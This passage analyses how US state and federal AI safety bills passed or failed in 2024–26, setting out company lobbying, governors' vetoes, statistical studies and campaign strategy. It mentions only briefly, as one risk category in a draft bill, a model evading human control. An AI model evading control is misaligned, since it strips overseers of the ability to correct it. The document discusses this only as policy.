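| SB 24-205, Colorado, 2024–26 | duties against discrimination | xAI sued | business, hospitals and schools wanted cuts; civil-rights groups and unions for | Polis signed with doubts | replaced before enforcement |
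| HB 2094, Virginia, 2025 | duties against discrimination | — | US Chamber of Commerce against; campaigners split | Youngkin against | vetoed |
| AB 1064, California, 2025 | ban on risky chatbots for children | OpenAI against | trade groups against; child-safety groups for | Newsom against | vetoed |
| SB 1119, California, 2026 | duties on children's chatbots, audits | OpenAI for | Chamber of Commerce wanted changes | Newsom for | signed |
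| SB 7 and SB 947, California, 2025–26 | limits on firing by software | — | unions for | Newsom against, then for a narrower bill | vetoed; successor signed |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | preemption | Microsoft and Meta for | governors, attorneys general and unions against | White House advisers for | Senate deleted it |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 2026 | forced restriction | Anthropic did not consent | — | Commerce Department imposed them | lifted after 19 days |

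Four of these measures dealt with the same kind of frontier risk and borrowed from one another, so their provisions are easier to compare.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | reasonable care; state could sue over harm | none for harm itself | ban on unreasonably risky releases, later dropped | none |
| Audits | yearly from 2026 | planned for 2030, cut before passage | none in the text that passed | yearly from 2028 |
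| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, narrow definition | 72 hours, later with a narrow definition | 72 hours, narrow definition |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | yes, but not for contractors | none | yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million; later $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

No state kept a duty of care or a ban on risky releases. Of these four measures, only the Illinois law includes audits, and two leading developers had endorsed that provision.

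### The strong claim

The strong version of the claim is that a safety provision passes only if the developers it binds support it or stop fighting it. This is hardest to reconcile with the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which became law even though the largest developers had lobbied to stay out of the Act. It is unclear whether the American firms were still fighting the final text, but that uncertainty is not evidence that they had accepted it.

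The American state laws fit this pattern better. However, New York and Illinois both started from California's text, so the three laws are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. California's law, SB 53, also fits only if silence counts as acceptance, because Google, Meta and OpenAI registered no position on it.

The claim that safety rules pass only when large AI companies accept them is therefore false as a general rule, but it fairly describes frontier safety laws in US states so far.

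### The weak claim

The weak claim is that a provision needs the support of some powerful organised interest to pass. New York is the hardest case for this claim. The governor's first offer contained neither a 72-hour deadline nor a new office with power to write rules, but the sponsors and the safety groups, which have few voters behind them, won both. Legislative leaders helped to negotiate both, so the claim holds only if those leaders count as a powerful organised interest.

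Strong backing is clearly not enough on its own, as Newsom's veto of AB 1064 showed.

### Governors, headlines, parties and types of rule

The executive's position matches the outcomes better than any other column in the first table. This is partly true by definition, since a governor who vetoes a bill opposes it. Only what executives said or did beforehand is independent evidence, such as Newsom's warning against too much regulation in May 2024. Colorado is the hardest case for this explanation because Polis signed a law in 2024 that he openly disliked, though he got his way two years later.

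A governor's caution can also reflect company power. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) distinguished instrumental power, which companies exert through lobbying and donations, from structural power, which comes from politicians' fear that firms will invest elsewhere and works even without lobbying. Structural power is greater over states than over countries because firms can move between states more easily. Hacker and Pierson used it to explain why American states did so little on social insurance before the Great Depression. Newsom and Hochul both worried about losing AI business, so company power may explain decisions that seem to be the governors' own.

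Public attention helps explain why SB 1119 passed so easily in 2026, but it poorly explains why AB 1064 failed even though two deaths had been widely reported.

The type of rule explains well which provisions in the table survived, since disclosure survived under three governors and liability for harm under none. The hardest case for this explanation is SB 1119, which has outside audits, penalties for each affected child and a right for families to sue, so expensive rules can evidently pass. But OpenAI supported that bill, so it can't be used to tell the effect of the type of rule from the effect of the company's consent. Whistleblower protection is a better test, because it is cheap and the trade associations objected to California's version. California passed it anyway, which is weak evidence that the type of rule matters.

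Partisanship is another possible explanation for which safety rules pass. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and a study of early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that the parties cooperated at first, partly because neither had claimed the issue as its own. Cooperation weakened as lobbying became better coordinated and legislators turned to stronger rules. The survey dates from 2021–22, and only about 2 per cent of the legislators who received it took part. Partisanship may help explain the Virginia veto, but Newsom, Hochul and Pritzker are all Democrats, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against.

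### How late endorsements inflate the count

Suppose, using invented numbers, that legislators introduce 100 safety bills and 32 pass. A researcher records the leading AI companies' final position on each bill.

| Companies' final position (hypothetical) | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the bill | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Did not support it | 4 | 56 | 7% |

The gap of 63 percentage points may partly reflect when the companies endorsed bills, although it looks like a veto. Suppose the companies endorsed 10 of the 28 successful bills only when passage already looked likely. Their support did not cause those bills to pass, so those bills belong in the second row. Suppose they endorsed another 10 only after sponsors had removed the parts the companies disliked. For simplicity, assume that the companies never changed position on a bill that failed.

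| Which support counts (hypothetical) | Passed with support | Passed without support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any support | 28 of 40 (70%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 63 points |
| Support before passage looked likely | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 40 points |
| Support for the bill as introduced | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 points |

The correction in the last row is probably too large. If the companies could have blocked the 10 amended bills, their consent mattered, and the sponsors amended the bills to get it. If the sponsors were instead trying to satisfy a nervous governor, the companies' consent came afterwards and changed nothing. The table would look the same in either case. Even the remaining 10 points could arise because companies endorse rules that cost them little to follow and that legislators like anyway.

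Several of the real endorsements came late. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after Wiener cut the bill back, and OpenAI's letter supporting SB 1119 is dated the same day as the amendment that narrowed the right to sue. SB 315 is the clearest exception. Both companies backed its audits before any public amendment, though they had negotiated in private.

Federal lobbying shows a similar pattern. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model and a network model to extract 279,104 positions from lobbying reports filed between 2009 and 2022. On bills that became law, recorded support rose sharply at the enactment stage, while opposition barely changed. On bills that presidents vetoed, opposition and requests for amendments rose after the floor vote.

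This could mean that groups rush to join the winning side, but the dates are imprecise. Lobbyists file quarterly, and Kim and colleagues assigned each report to the stage the bill had reached by the filing deadline. A group that lobbied for a bill in April and reported it in July, after the president had signed it, would appear to have supported it late.

### When support is not sincere

A company may endorse a bill it would rather not have. Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, studied Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people that Congress passed in 1965. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers had said that industry could strongly support one of the programme's main parts. But Broockman's archival evidence shows that the main business groups opposed Medicare and backed limited alternatives because they expected something larger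 to pass. To detect this kind of support, he recommends comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences.

Swenson, in *Misrepresented Interests*, objects that scholars too readily dismiss real business support for moderate reform as camouflage. He also stresses how divided businesses were over health care, and AI companies are divided too. Broockman's suspicion fits OpenAI fairly well, since it switched from supporting a liability shield to supporting audits within about a month of bad publicity. It fits Anthropic, which opposed the shield from early on, less well.

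Hacker and Pierson add that the final vote may be a poor measure of influence, because a group can keep strong options off the agenda and then lose the vote between two mild ones. In Illinois, trade associations lost on audits, but the sponsor had already given up liability for harm to children after private talks about "red lines". A count of votes on SB 315 would show the industry's defeat but not that earlier concession.

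### How famous cases distort the picture

Suppose journalists cover every bill that passes or is vetoed, but ignore bills that die in committee. Suppose also that, in the last row of the hypothetical table, which counts only support for the bill as introduced, all 12 failed bills with company support died in committee, as did 50 of the 56 failed bills without it. Journalists would then cover 8 bills with early support, all of which passed, and 30 without it, of which 24 passed. Company support would appear to guarantee passage, and the gap in pass rates would double from 10 percentage points to 20.

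The real cases have the same bias, since most of them reached a vote or a governor's desk. SB 3444, however, died in committee even though OpenAI backed it. The case studies by Jacobson and colleagues have a different problem because they cover only laws that passed. That is a reasonable way to learn how parties cooperate, but it can't show how those laws differ from bills that failed.

Groups with little money have to concentrate on the biggest and most contentious issues, while businesses can also pursue many smaller goals, according to an article on Good Authority, a political science site. Safety groups could therefore lose more often than companies even if both had equal influence over any given bill.

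### What the statistical studies measured

Larger samples reduce the bias towards famous cases. But none of the main statistical studies of AI bills reports how companies' positions affected passage.

The Brookings study *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tracked 386 state bills up to 20 October 2025. In the category it calls responsible governance, which mostly concerns how governments organise their own oversight, 44 of 114 bills (38.6 per cent) had passed. In transparency and trust, 15.5 per cent had passed.

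This seems to show that some types of rule pass far more easily than others, but most of the bills were still pending. Of the 50 governance bills that had passed or failed, 88 per cent had passed. About 80 per cent of transparency bills were still pending, and about 78 per cent of the rest had passed. The final gap in pass rates could be much smaller than 38.6 per cent against 15.5 per cent, depending on what became of the pending bills.

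To explain the results, Denford and colleagues compared states rather than individual bills. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome. The conditions were income, poverty, workforce skills, business environment, the governor's party and voters' party leaning.

High income with a Democratic-leaning electorate was one combination associated with bills not passing. Denford and colleagues speculate that powerful technology industries in such states persuade legislators to stall, but they had no lobbying data to test this. Their strongest result weighs against it, since bills were most likely to remain unpassed in states with a weak business environment. They suggest that too few companies in those states push for rules or supply expertise.

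It is also hard to separate industry pressure from ambitious bills by comparing states. California, New York and Illinois are among the wealthy, Democratic-leaning states that introduce the most AI bills, according to *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). California is also home to most of the leading developers.

Kim analysed more than 600 state bills in a 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*. A bill was more likely to pass if its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, which supports the view that executives matter. Passage also became more likely with "coalition size", which is the number of legislators who co-sponsor the bill and doesn't include outside groups. Legislators, like companies, may sign on because a bill already looks likely to pass.

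In Congress, AI bills with more sponsors stalled more often. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin studied 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 for *From Proposals to Enactment*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Three had passed, none of them on AI safety, and 89 had stalled in committee.

There are several reasons to doubt the finding on sponsors:

- The p-value was 0.027. With twelve predictors, the correction that the study describes would normally require about 0.004, unless the printed figure already includes it.
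- Bills that received no action at all have their own category. If the model counts them as "not stalled", a popular bill that reaches a committee and stops there looks worse than one that everybody ignored.
- The paper says that 4.23 per cent of bills passed or were voted down, but its own counts give 4 out of 150, or 2.7 per cent.

*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, is the largest study so far, covering 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026. It separately models whether a bill gets a floor vote and whether it then becomes law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to getting a floor vote, and agreement between the parties mattered most in whether a bill then became law. A company might influence either step, by asking a committee chair to shelve a bill or by splitting the parties. The model could record the result without showing that the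 company caused it.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found that 27 of 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022 became law. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. There was weaker evidence that Democratic control made adoption more likely, and Democratic legislators were more likely to vote for consumer protection. The adoption models include no measure of lobbying. They also use a national inflation figure with only one value a year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other events in the same year. The data end before ChatGPT's release, and Parinandi called the study "already dated" in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*.

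### Money and the status quo

Most AI bills fail whether or not a large company opposes them. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that governors had signed 219 of the 1,065 state AI bills active that year, or 21 per cent. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a much lower historical US rate of 14 in 558, or about 2.5 per cent. To show that companies have a veto, researchers would need to find that the bills companies oppose fail more often than comparable bills they leave alone.

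Research on lobbying in general also finds that policy is hard to change. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60 per cent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

Money may still matter, because existing policy may already reflect the advantages of wealthy groups, which then have to spend only enough to keep it. AI companies fit this pattern fairly well. They failed to get a broad copyright exception in Britain, a liability shield in Illinois and a federal ban on state laws, all of which required changing existing policy. They did better when they only had to keep strong frontier rules from becoming law.

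In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared what average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups wanted with what the federal government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes. They found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

Bashir (2015) critiqued that analysis. Average and affluent citizens often want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes shaped policy. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, also cite research showing that state policy mostly follows majority opinion and that interest groups explain little of the rest.

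Neither study settles the question for AI. A finding that holds on average across hundreds of issues may not hold for a new industry with a few very rich companies, especially when those companies disagree with one another.

### The data that would settle it

The dataset closest to what this question needs is CHORUS, which Hall and colleagues built from lobbying and testimony records. It contains about 13 million positions, most of them dated, on bills in 17 states. It covers Illinois and Colorado, but not California or New York, and it ends before the main AI bills. Its numerical scale also omits the most important distinction for this question. It counts "support with amendments" as plain support, so a company that demands the end of liability would get the same score as one that supports the bill as written.

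In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Other researchers could compare the same comments with what agencies later wrote. Tran and colleagues note that a close match would not prove capture.

A good test would include every frontier safety bill that legislators introduce, including those that die in committee. For each version of the text, researchers would need:

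- each company's dated position and the changes it requested in private
- what its trade associations requested, and which members agreed
- the governor's demands, with dates
- an estimate of the bill's chances made before each endorsement

The private requests are the hardest to get. Public-records laws may produce letters to a governor's office, but phone calls leave little behind.

Even complete records would leave some doubt, because companies and legislators react to the same scandals and elections. It would be most useful to see a company change its position for a reason unrelated to the bill, such as a merger or a new chief executive, while the bill's text and the governor stayed the same. If several bills passed after a company began supporting them, or failed after it began opposing them, that would be good evidence that the company's consent mattered.

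## What the evidence means for people who campaign for safety rules

Campaigners have to choose a strategy before anyone knows exactly how much the companies' consent matters. They can negotiate with AI companies, ally with other organised interests, put electoral pressure on politicians, work through security agencies, or prepare bills to introduce after an accident. Most groups do several of these at once, but each approach tends to produce a different kind of rule.

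### Negotiating with AI companies

When a company endorses a rule that will bind it, its trade association's objections carry less weight and a cautious governor has less to fear. The strongest example is Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic backed a yearly audit requirement that nobody in the House voted against. The sponsor had earlier dropped liability for harm to children after private talks, seemingly in exchange for that support. Negotiation tends to produce duties to publish, report and undergo audits, which the leading companies already partly fulfil. It has not produced a state law that makes them liable for a disaster.

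In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The risk also had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have preempted some state laws.

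Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says Anthropic's bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. In June the Commerce Department had used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market without proving anything as specific as the bill would require. A court might reject such a loose use of that law, though, so the bill's narrower power could be more useful if it survived a lawsuit.

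Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company said it would revise the draft after the backlash. Safety groups could apply this pressure because they were willing to criticise the developer closest to them.

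Some critics doubt that safety campaigners will stay willing to oppose AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the companies. This philanthropic movement supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Encode has kept more distance from the companies. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel at his home in 2025, but Qureshi, who interviewed Encode's founder, noted that the founder would still have to negotiate with OpenAI for years.

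### Allying with creators, unions, child-safety groups and attorneys general

Allies give safety groups things the groups lack, such as a union's members, a publisher's newspapers or an attorney general's power to sue. Safety groups and their allies had their strongest joint success in 2025, when they defeated a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. As in Britain's copyright dispute, the coalition's members only had to oppose the same proposal.

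When such a coalition writes a new law, the rules usually reflect the concerns of its strongest members, such as payment for creators or limits on automated firing. California's Adam's Law requires outside audits, but an audit of how a chatbot treats children won't necessarily reveal whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. Safety groups also lose some freedom to bargain, since a deal that suits them may betray an ally.

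### Electoral pressure

Politicians take a group more seriously if it can make them lose an election or an endorsement. In the strongest example, unions demanded that Newsom sign nine AI bills if he wanted their support for a presidential run, and he signed seven. Electoral pressure tends to produce rules about jobs, children or data centres, which a candidate can explain in a short advertisement.

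No safety group has matched the unions' result on a frontier bill. In July 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Flood* that the spending war in New York's 12th district had scared some politicians away from AI altogether. But many candidates paid for ads attacking the industry later in the campaign.

Partisanship is another possible drawback. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that partisan support does little harm to a policy that is already popular, because the other party hurts itself by opposing it. garrison cites Trump's retreat on tariffs under intense partisan criticism. That example shows that a president can give way on an unpopular policy, but a federal safety law would also need Republican senators to vote for something their opponents had campaigned on.

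### Working through security agencies

Security officials can test models, use secret intelligence and sometimes stop a release without waiting for Congress. The export controls on Anthropic are the strongest example of this power, though there is little sign that campaigners caused them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration's AI task force also asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois each had to pass a law to set up theirs.

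This route favours testing before release, protection against theft and limits on who may use a model. It is less likely to give people access to safety reports or a right to compensation. Outsiders may be unable to read the rules, and the next president can drop them. Security agencies may also want powerful models for themselves, or want the US to build them faster than China.

Renaming AI safety "AI security" won't remove these conflicts. Leicht warned in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (February 2025) that officials would recognise the old programme if campaigners changed only its name. He thought campaigners would first have to decide which of their earlier demands to give up.

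### Having a bill ready after an incident

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run mostly separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and political events such as elections. A policy window opens when someone can join the three. It may close within weeks, so advocates who start drafting proposals only after a disaster will often be too late.

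The EU's ban on AI systems that make fake nude pictures is the best example of a scandal leading to a safety rule. The Grok scandal broke while Parliament and the Council were already amending the AI Act, so legislators could add the ban to that bill. The ban is narrow and targets what caused the outrage, which is typical of rules passed this way.

In the months after OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, officials sent questions to companies and six firms signed a nonbinding accord in Washington, but Congress passed no frontier safety law. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how quickly attention can fade. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, and by early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit".

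The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a bill mainly to have it ready for a crisis. The drafters learned from staff at NIST, the federal standards agency, that the agency did not want to enforce safety rules, so they decided that the Commerce Department would need a new office. Drafting early lets campaigners find such problems before an accident instead of in the week after one.

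Governments can prepare too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's capacity to act later. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far sought policies that keep options open and make it possible to react quickly.

Leicht pointed out the risk that the first serious accident will be a catastrophe. Opponents can also have a bill ready. Hashim feared that passing Anthropic's draft would end the chance for stronger rules, because legislators who have just passed an AI safety law may feel they have dealt with the problem.

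### Is the older approach obsolete?

Leicht argued in February 2025 that safety experts had succeeded in 2023 because they were often the first people to explain AI to politicians, including Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Two years later, politicians thought they understood AI, and an aide could easily find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. He said safety groups lacked all three things that usually make politicians care: voters who rank the issue highly, a party that has adopted it, and proposals uncontroversial enough to pass quietly with votes from both sides.

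Leicht warned against "poisoned wins", such as broad state AI bills or alliances with industries that fear losing jobs, because opponents would blame safety groups for every unpopular rule in them. In September, his *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* also argued against a mass movement. He argued that safety demands need to change with the technology, and that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would by then have been useless. He also expected more popular causes to take over such a movement. He preferred narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as Encode, which speaks for young people.

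Leicht's alternative, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, was for Congress to override a fairly broad range of state laws in exchange for strong federal duties on frontier developers. He thought a federal copy of SB 53 would not be enough, and wanted at least light testing before release or rules that cover a company as a whole instead of each model. Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* describes people at the Curve conference debating much the same "grand bargain". Leicht wanted a quick deal because he expected voters' worries about jobs and children to push aside both safety advocates and the "accelerationists" who oppose them and want faster AI development.

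Later events have weakened his case on timing. SB 53 came out of the kind of state fight he had advised against, and Illinois then improved on it. Over time, sponsors in Congress also offered more regulation in exchange for less preemption. But those are only offers, and a deal in 2025 might have produced a federal law by now. His fear that popular issues would crowd out frontier safety seems better founded, since some of California's toughest new duties in 2026 concern children's chatbots.

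In *The Flood*, Leicht criticised safety groups for attacking the Trahan–Obernolte draft so fiercely. One advertisement against preemption showed a candlelight vigil for dead children, and the campaign ignored the draft's safety rules. He conceded that the draft would probably have failed anyway and that its critics' strategy was not unreasonable. He now wanted many separate safety groups and funders, so that a politician who disagreed with one could turn to another. This extended an older idea. In *Threading the Needle*, he lists a February 2025 post on "unbundling" the safety pitch.

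Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite, that safety advocates need a much broader base. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. McCoy's view fits the record of the unions and child-safety groups better than Leicht's preference for quiet deals does, but it doesn't answer Leicht's worry about what those groups will ask for.

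Former Center for AI Policy staff want to move resources from research to advocacy. They estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and called this ratio backwards. They think the main problem is that companies profit from releasing models early while the public bears much of the risk, and that more research won't change this.

They are probably right about the balance, but some research determines whether a law survives. Opponents in Illinois said there was no agreed way to audit a frontier model, and missing technical standards gave the EU a good reason to delay its high-risk rules. Work on audit methods would help a campaign more than another general argument for regulating AI.

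### Whether to lead with extinction

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores probably compare the topics with one another rather than show the percentage of people who would act.

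This is decent evidence against using warnings about extinction to draw people to a town hall. It is weaker evidence against using them to persuade legislators, since a three-person team at ControlAI won public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians by warning about catastrophic risk. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the US, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

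A campaign can therefore talk about different risks to different audiences, if it is honest about what it wants from each. Keeping those audiences together is harder. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests concern about concentrated power as common ground. People who share that concern can still disagree about whether the first law should tax AI companies, break them up or audit them.

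### Could safety rules help the biggest companies?

R Street explains how a rule can protect a company from competition even if the company has to obey it. Many compliance costs hardly depend on a firm's size. If a safety programme costs $20 million a year, a developer with 100 million subscribers pays 20 cents per subscriber, while a newcomer with one million pays $20 and has to charge more or earn less.

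Large developers also know more about AI than the officials who regulate it, so they can suggest legal definitions that put the burden on others. They already have lobbyists, while companies that haven't been founded yet don't. They also have a motive to limit competition, which R Street says has cut the quality-adjusted price of generative models by about 80 per cent since 2023. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated and less transparent.

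Critics of the industry fear a different kind of capture, one that leaves the rules too weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly worried that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with skewed priorities. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. Seven mentioned the industry's social status, and seven its influence over the media.

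Companies can shape the agenda without asking for specific wording in a bill, because a senator who believes Congress will not slow AI down is unlikely to draft a bill to do so. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often described AI development as unstoppable. A vice president of the chipmaker Nvidia testified that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". The study argues that such language led Senator Richard Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not slow AI down.

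In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies use technical safety measures such as evaluations and benchmarks to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. *AI Safety* (2024) claims that talk of AI safety moved the EU's attention from harm to individuals towards the safety of the AI itself. But manufacturers' lobbying and missing standards explain the EU's later delay of its rules for high-risk AI better than talk of AI safety does.

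The lobbying record fits the fear of weak rules better than it fits R Street's theory. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, and the laws in both California and New York became lighter before they took effect. Ball (2025), who is sceptical of a central AI regulator, also observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep rivals out. He worries more that other interests would capture the regulator.

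Defenders of the state laws reply that small firms are exempt, which is largely true because most duties in the three laws apply only above a revenue threshold. Ball warns that thresholds based on training computation, like the EU's, cover more firms, including smaller ones, as technology advances. In California, trade associations wanted SB 53 to cover small developers too, but the sponsor kept the exemption.

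A weak law can be strengthened later, but not automatically. California followed SB 243, its law on children's chatbots, with the much tougher SB 1119 in less than a year, after campaigners threatened a ballot measure. Illinois added audits to California's frontier rules, though a federal ceiling on state rules could have prevented this. But Hochul used the same California text to cut back New York's bill, and Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one.

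R Street would rather have competing private bodies set the rules, and offers credit-rating agencies as a model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid those agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Ball's version has more safeguards: government would license the private bodies, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. But a private body that wants to keep its clients would still have a reason to be lenient.

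### When an ally accepts a carve-out

Allies can want different remedies for good reasons. A licence fee, for example, pays a novelist but doesn't make a model less dangerous. In Britain, ministers planned to cover frontier safety and copyright in one large bill, and neither became law.

Allied groups can also settle at different times. Suppose a child-safety group and an AI safety group both support a bill that limits children's chatbots and requires audits of frontier models. AI companies then offer to drop their opposition if the sponsor removes the audits. The numbers below are invented. Each group's expected gain is the chance that the bill passes times the value the group puts on the law.

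| | Full bill | Bill without audits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 50% | 90% |
| Value to child-safety group | 10 | 10 |
| Its expected gain | 5 | 9 |
| Value to AI safety group | 10 | 1 |
| Its expected gain | 5 | 0.9 |

The child-safety group does better by accepting, and its choice would be understandable. It would refuse only if it valued the audits at 8 or more, almost as much as the protection for children. The AI safety group loses most of what it wanted, and the child-safety group may not join a second campaign for audits alone.

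Blackburn briefly accepted a similar offer in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act contains a less obvious version. It exempts state laws on minors from preemption, which gives child-safety groups less reason to fight for the Illinois audit law. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected that a preemption bill strong enough to convince these groups would be hard to defeat.

The AI safety group can improve its position before the offer comes. It could lobby for its ally's next bill in return for support on the audits, or have the auditors also check protections for children, so that the ally loses something if the audits are dropped. It could also put the audits in a separate bill, where they might fail but nobody could trade them away to save the chatbot rules.

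### Tests for a campaign

A campaign should list every committee chair, chamber and executive that can block its bill, and find out what each wants before the final vote. In New York, supporters won large majorities and then had to bargain with a governor who wanted a different law. If the governor is the main obstacle, an endorsement from a union whose support the governor needs may achieve more than another hundred from researchers.

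It is best to ask each ally early and in private what it would settle for, using a specific offer, such as the chatbot rules without the audits. An ally who would accept that is still useful, but the campaign shouldn't count its votes when the audits are at stake. The same goes for companies. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post by an adviser to Guardrails Alliance, predicts that no frontier developer will be an ally when a bill would substantially limit its power. That is a sensible default assumption, and a company can disprove it by publicly defending a clause that goes against its own interests.

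A campaign should decide in advance which clauses a bill must keep. Campaigners tend to defend the numbers that appear in headlines. New York's sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports but lost the broad definition of an incident, which mattered more. A campaign should also decide when it would withdraw its support, and whether the sponsor would care. Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it, and the bill still passed.

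A safety law is easier to defend after enactment if someone already benefits from it. Nobody yet benefited from Colorado's law when its opponents renewed their campaign. An early start date helps, as does funding the regulator through fees or creating a profession that earns money from compliance. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, which gives opponents at least one more full year to weaken the requirement. Safety groups could use that time to persuade developers to commission similar audits voluntarily and publish the results. Legislators would then have evidence of the audits' costs and findings, and auditors would have a financial reason to defend the requirement.
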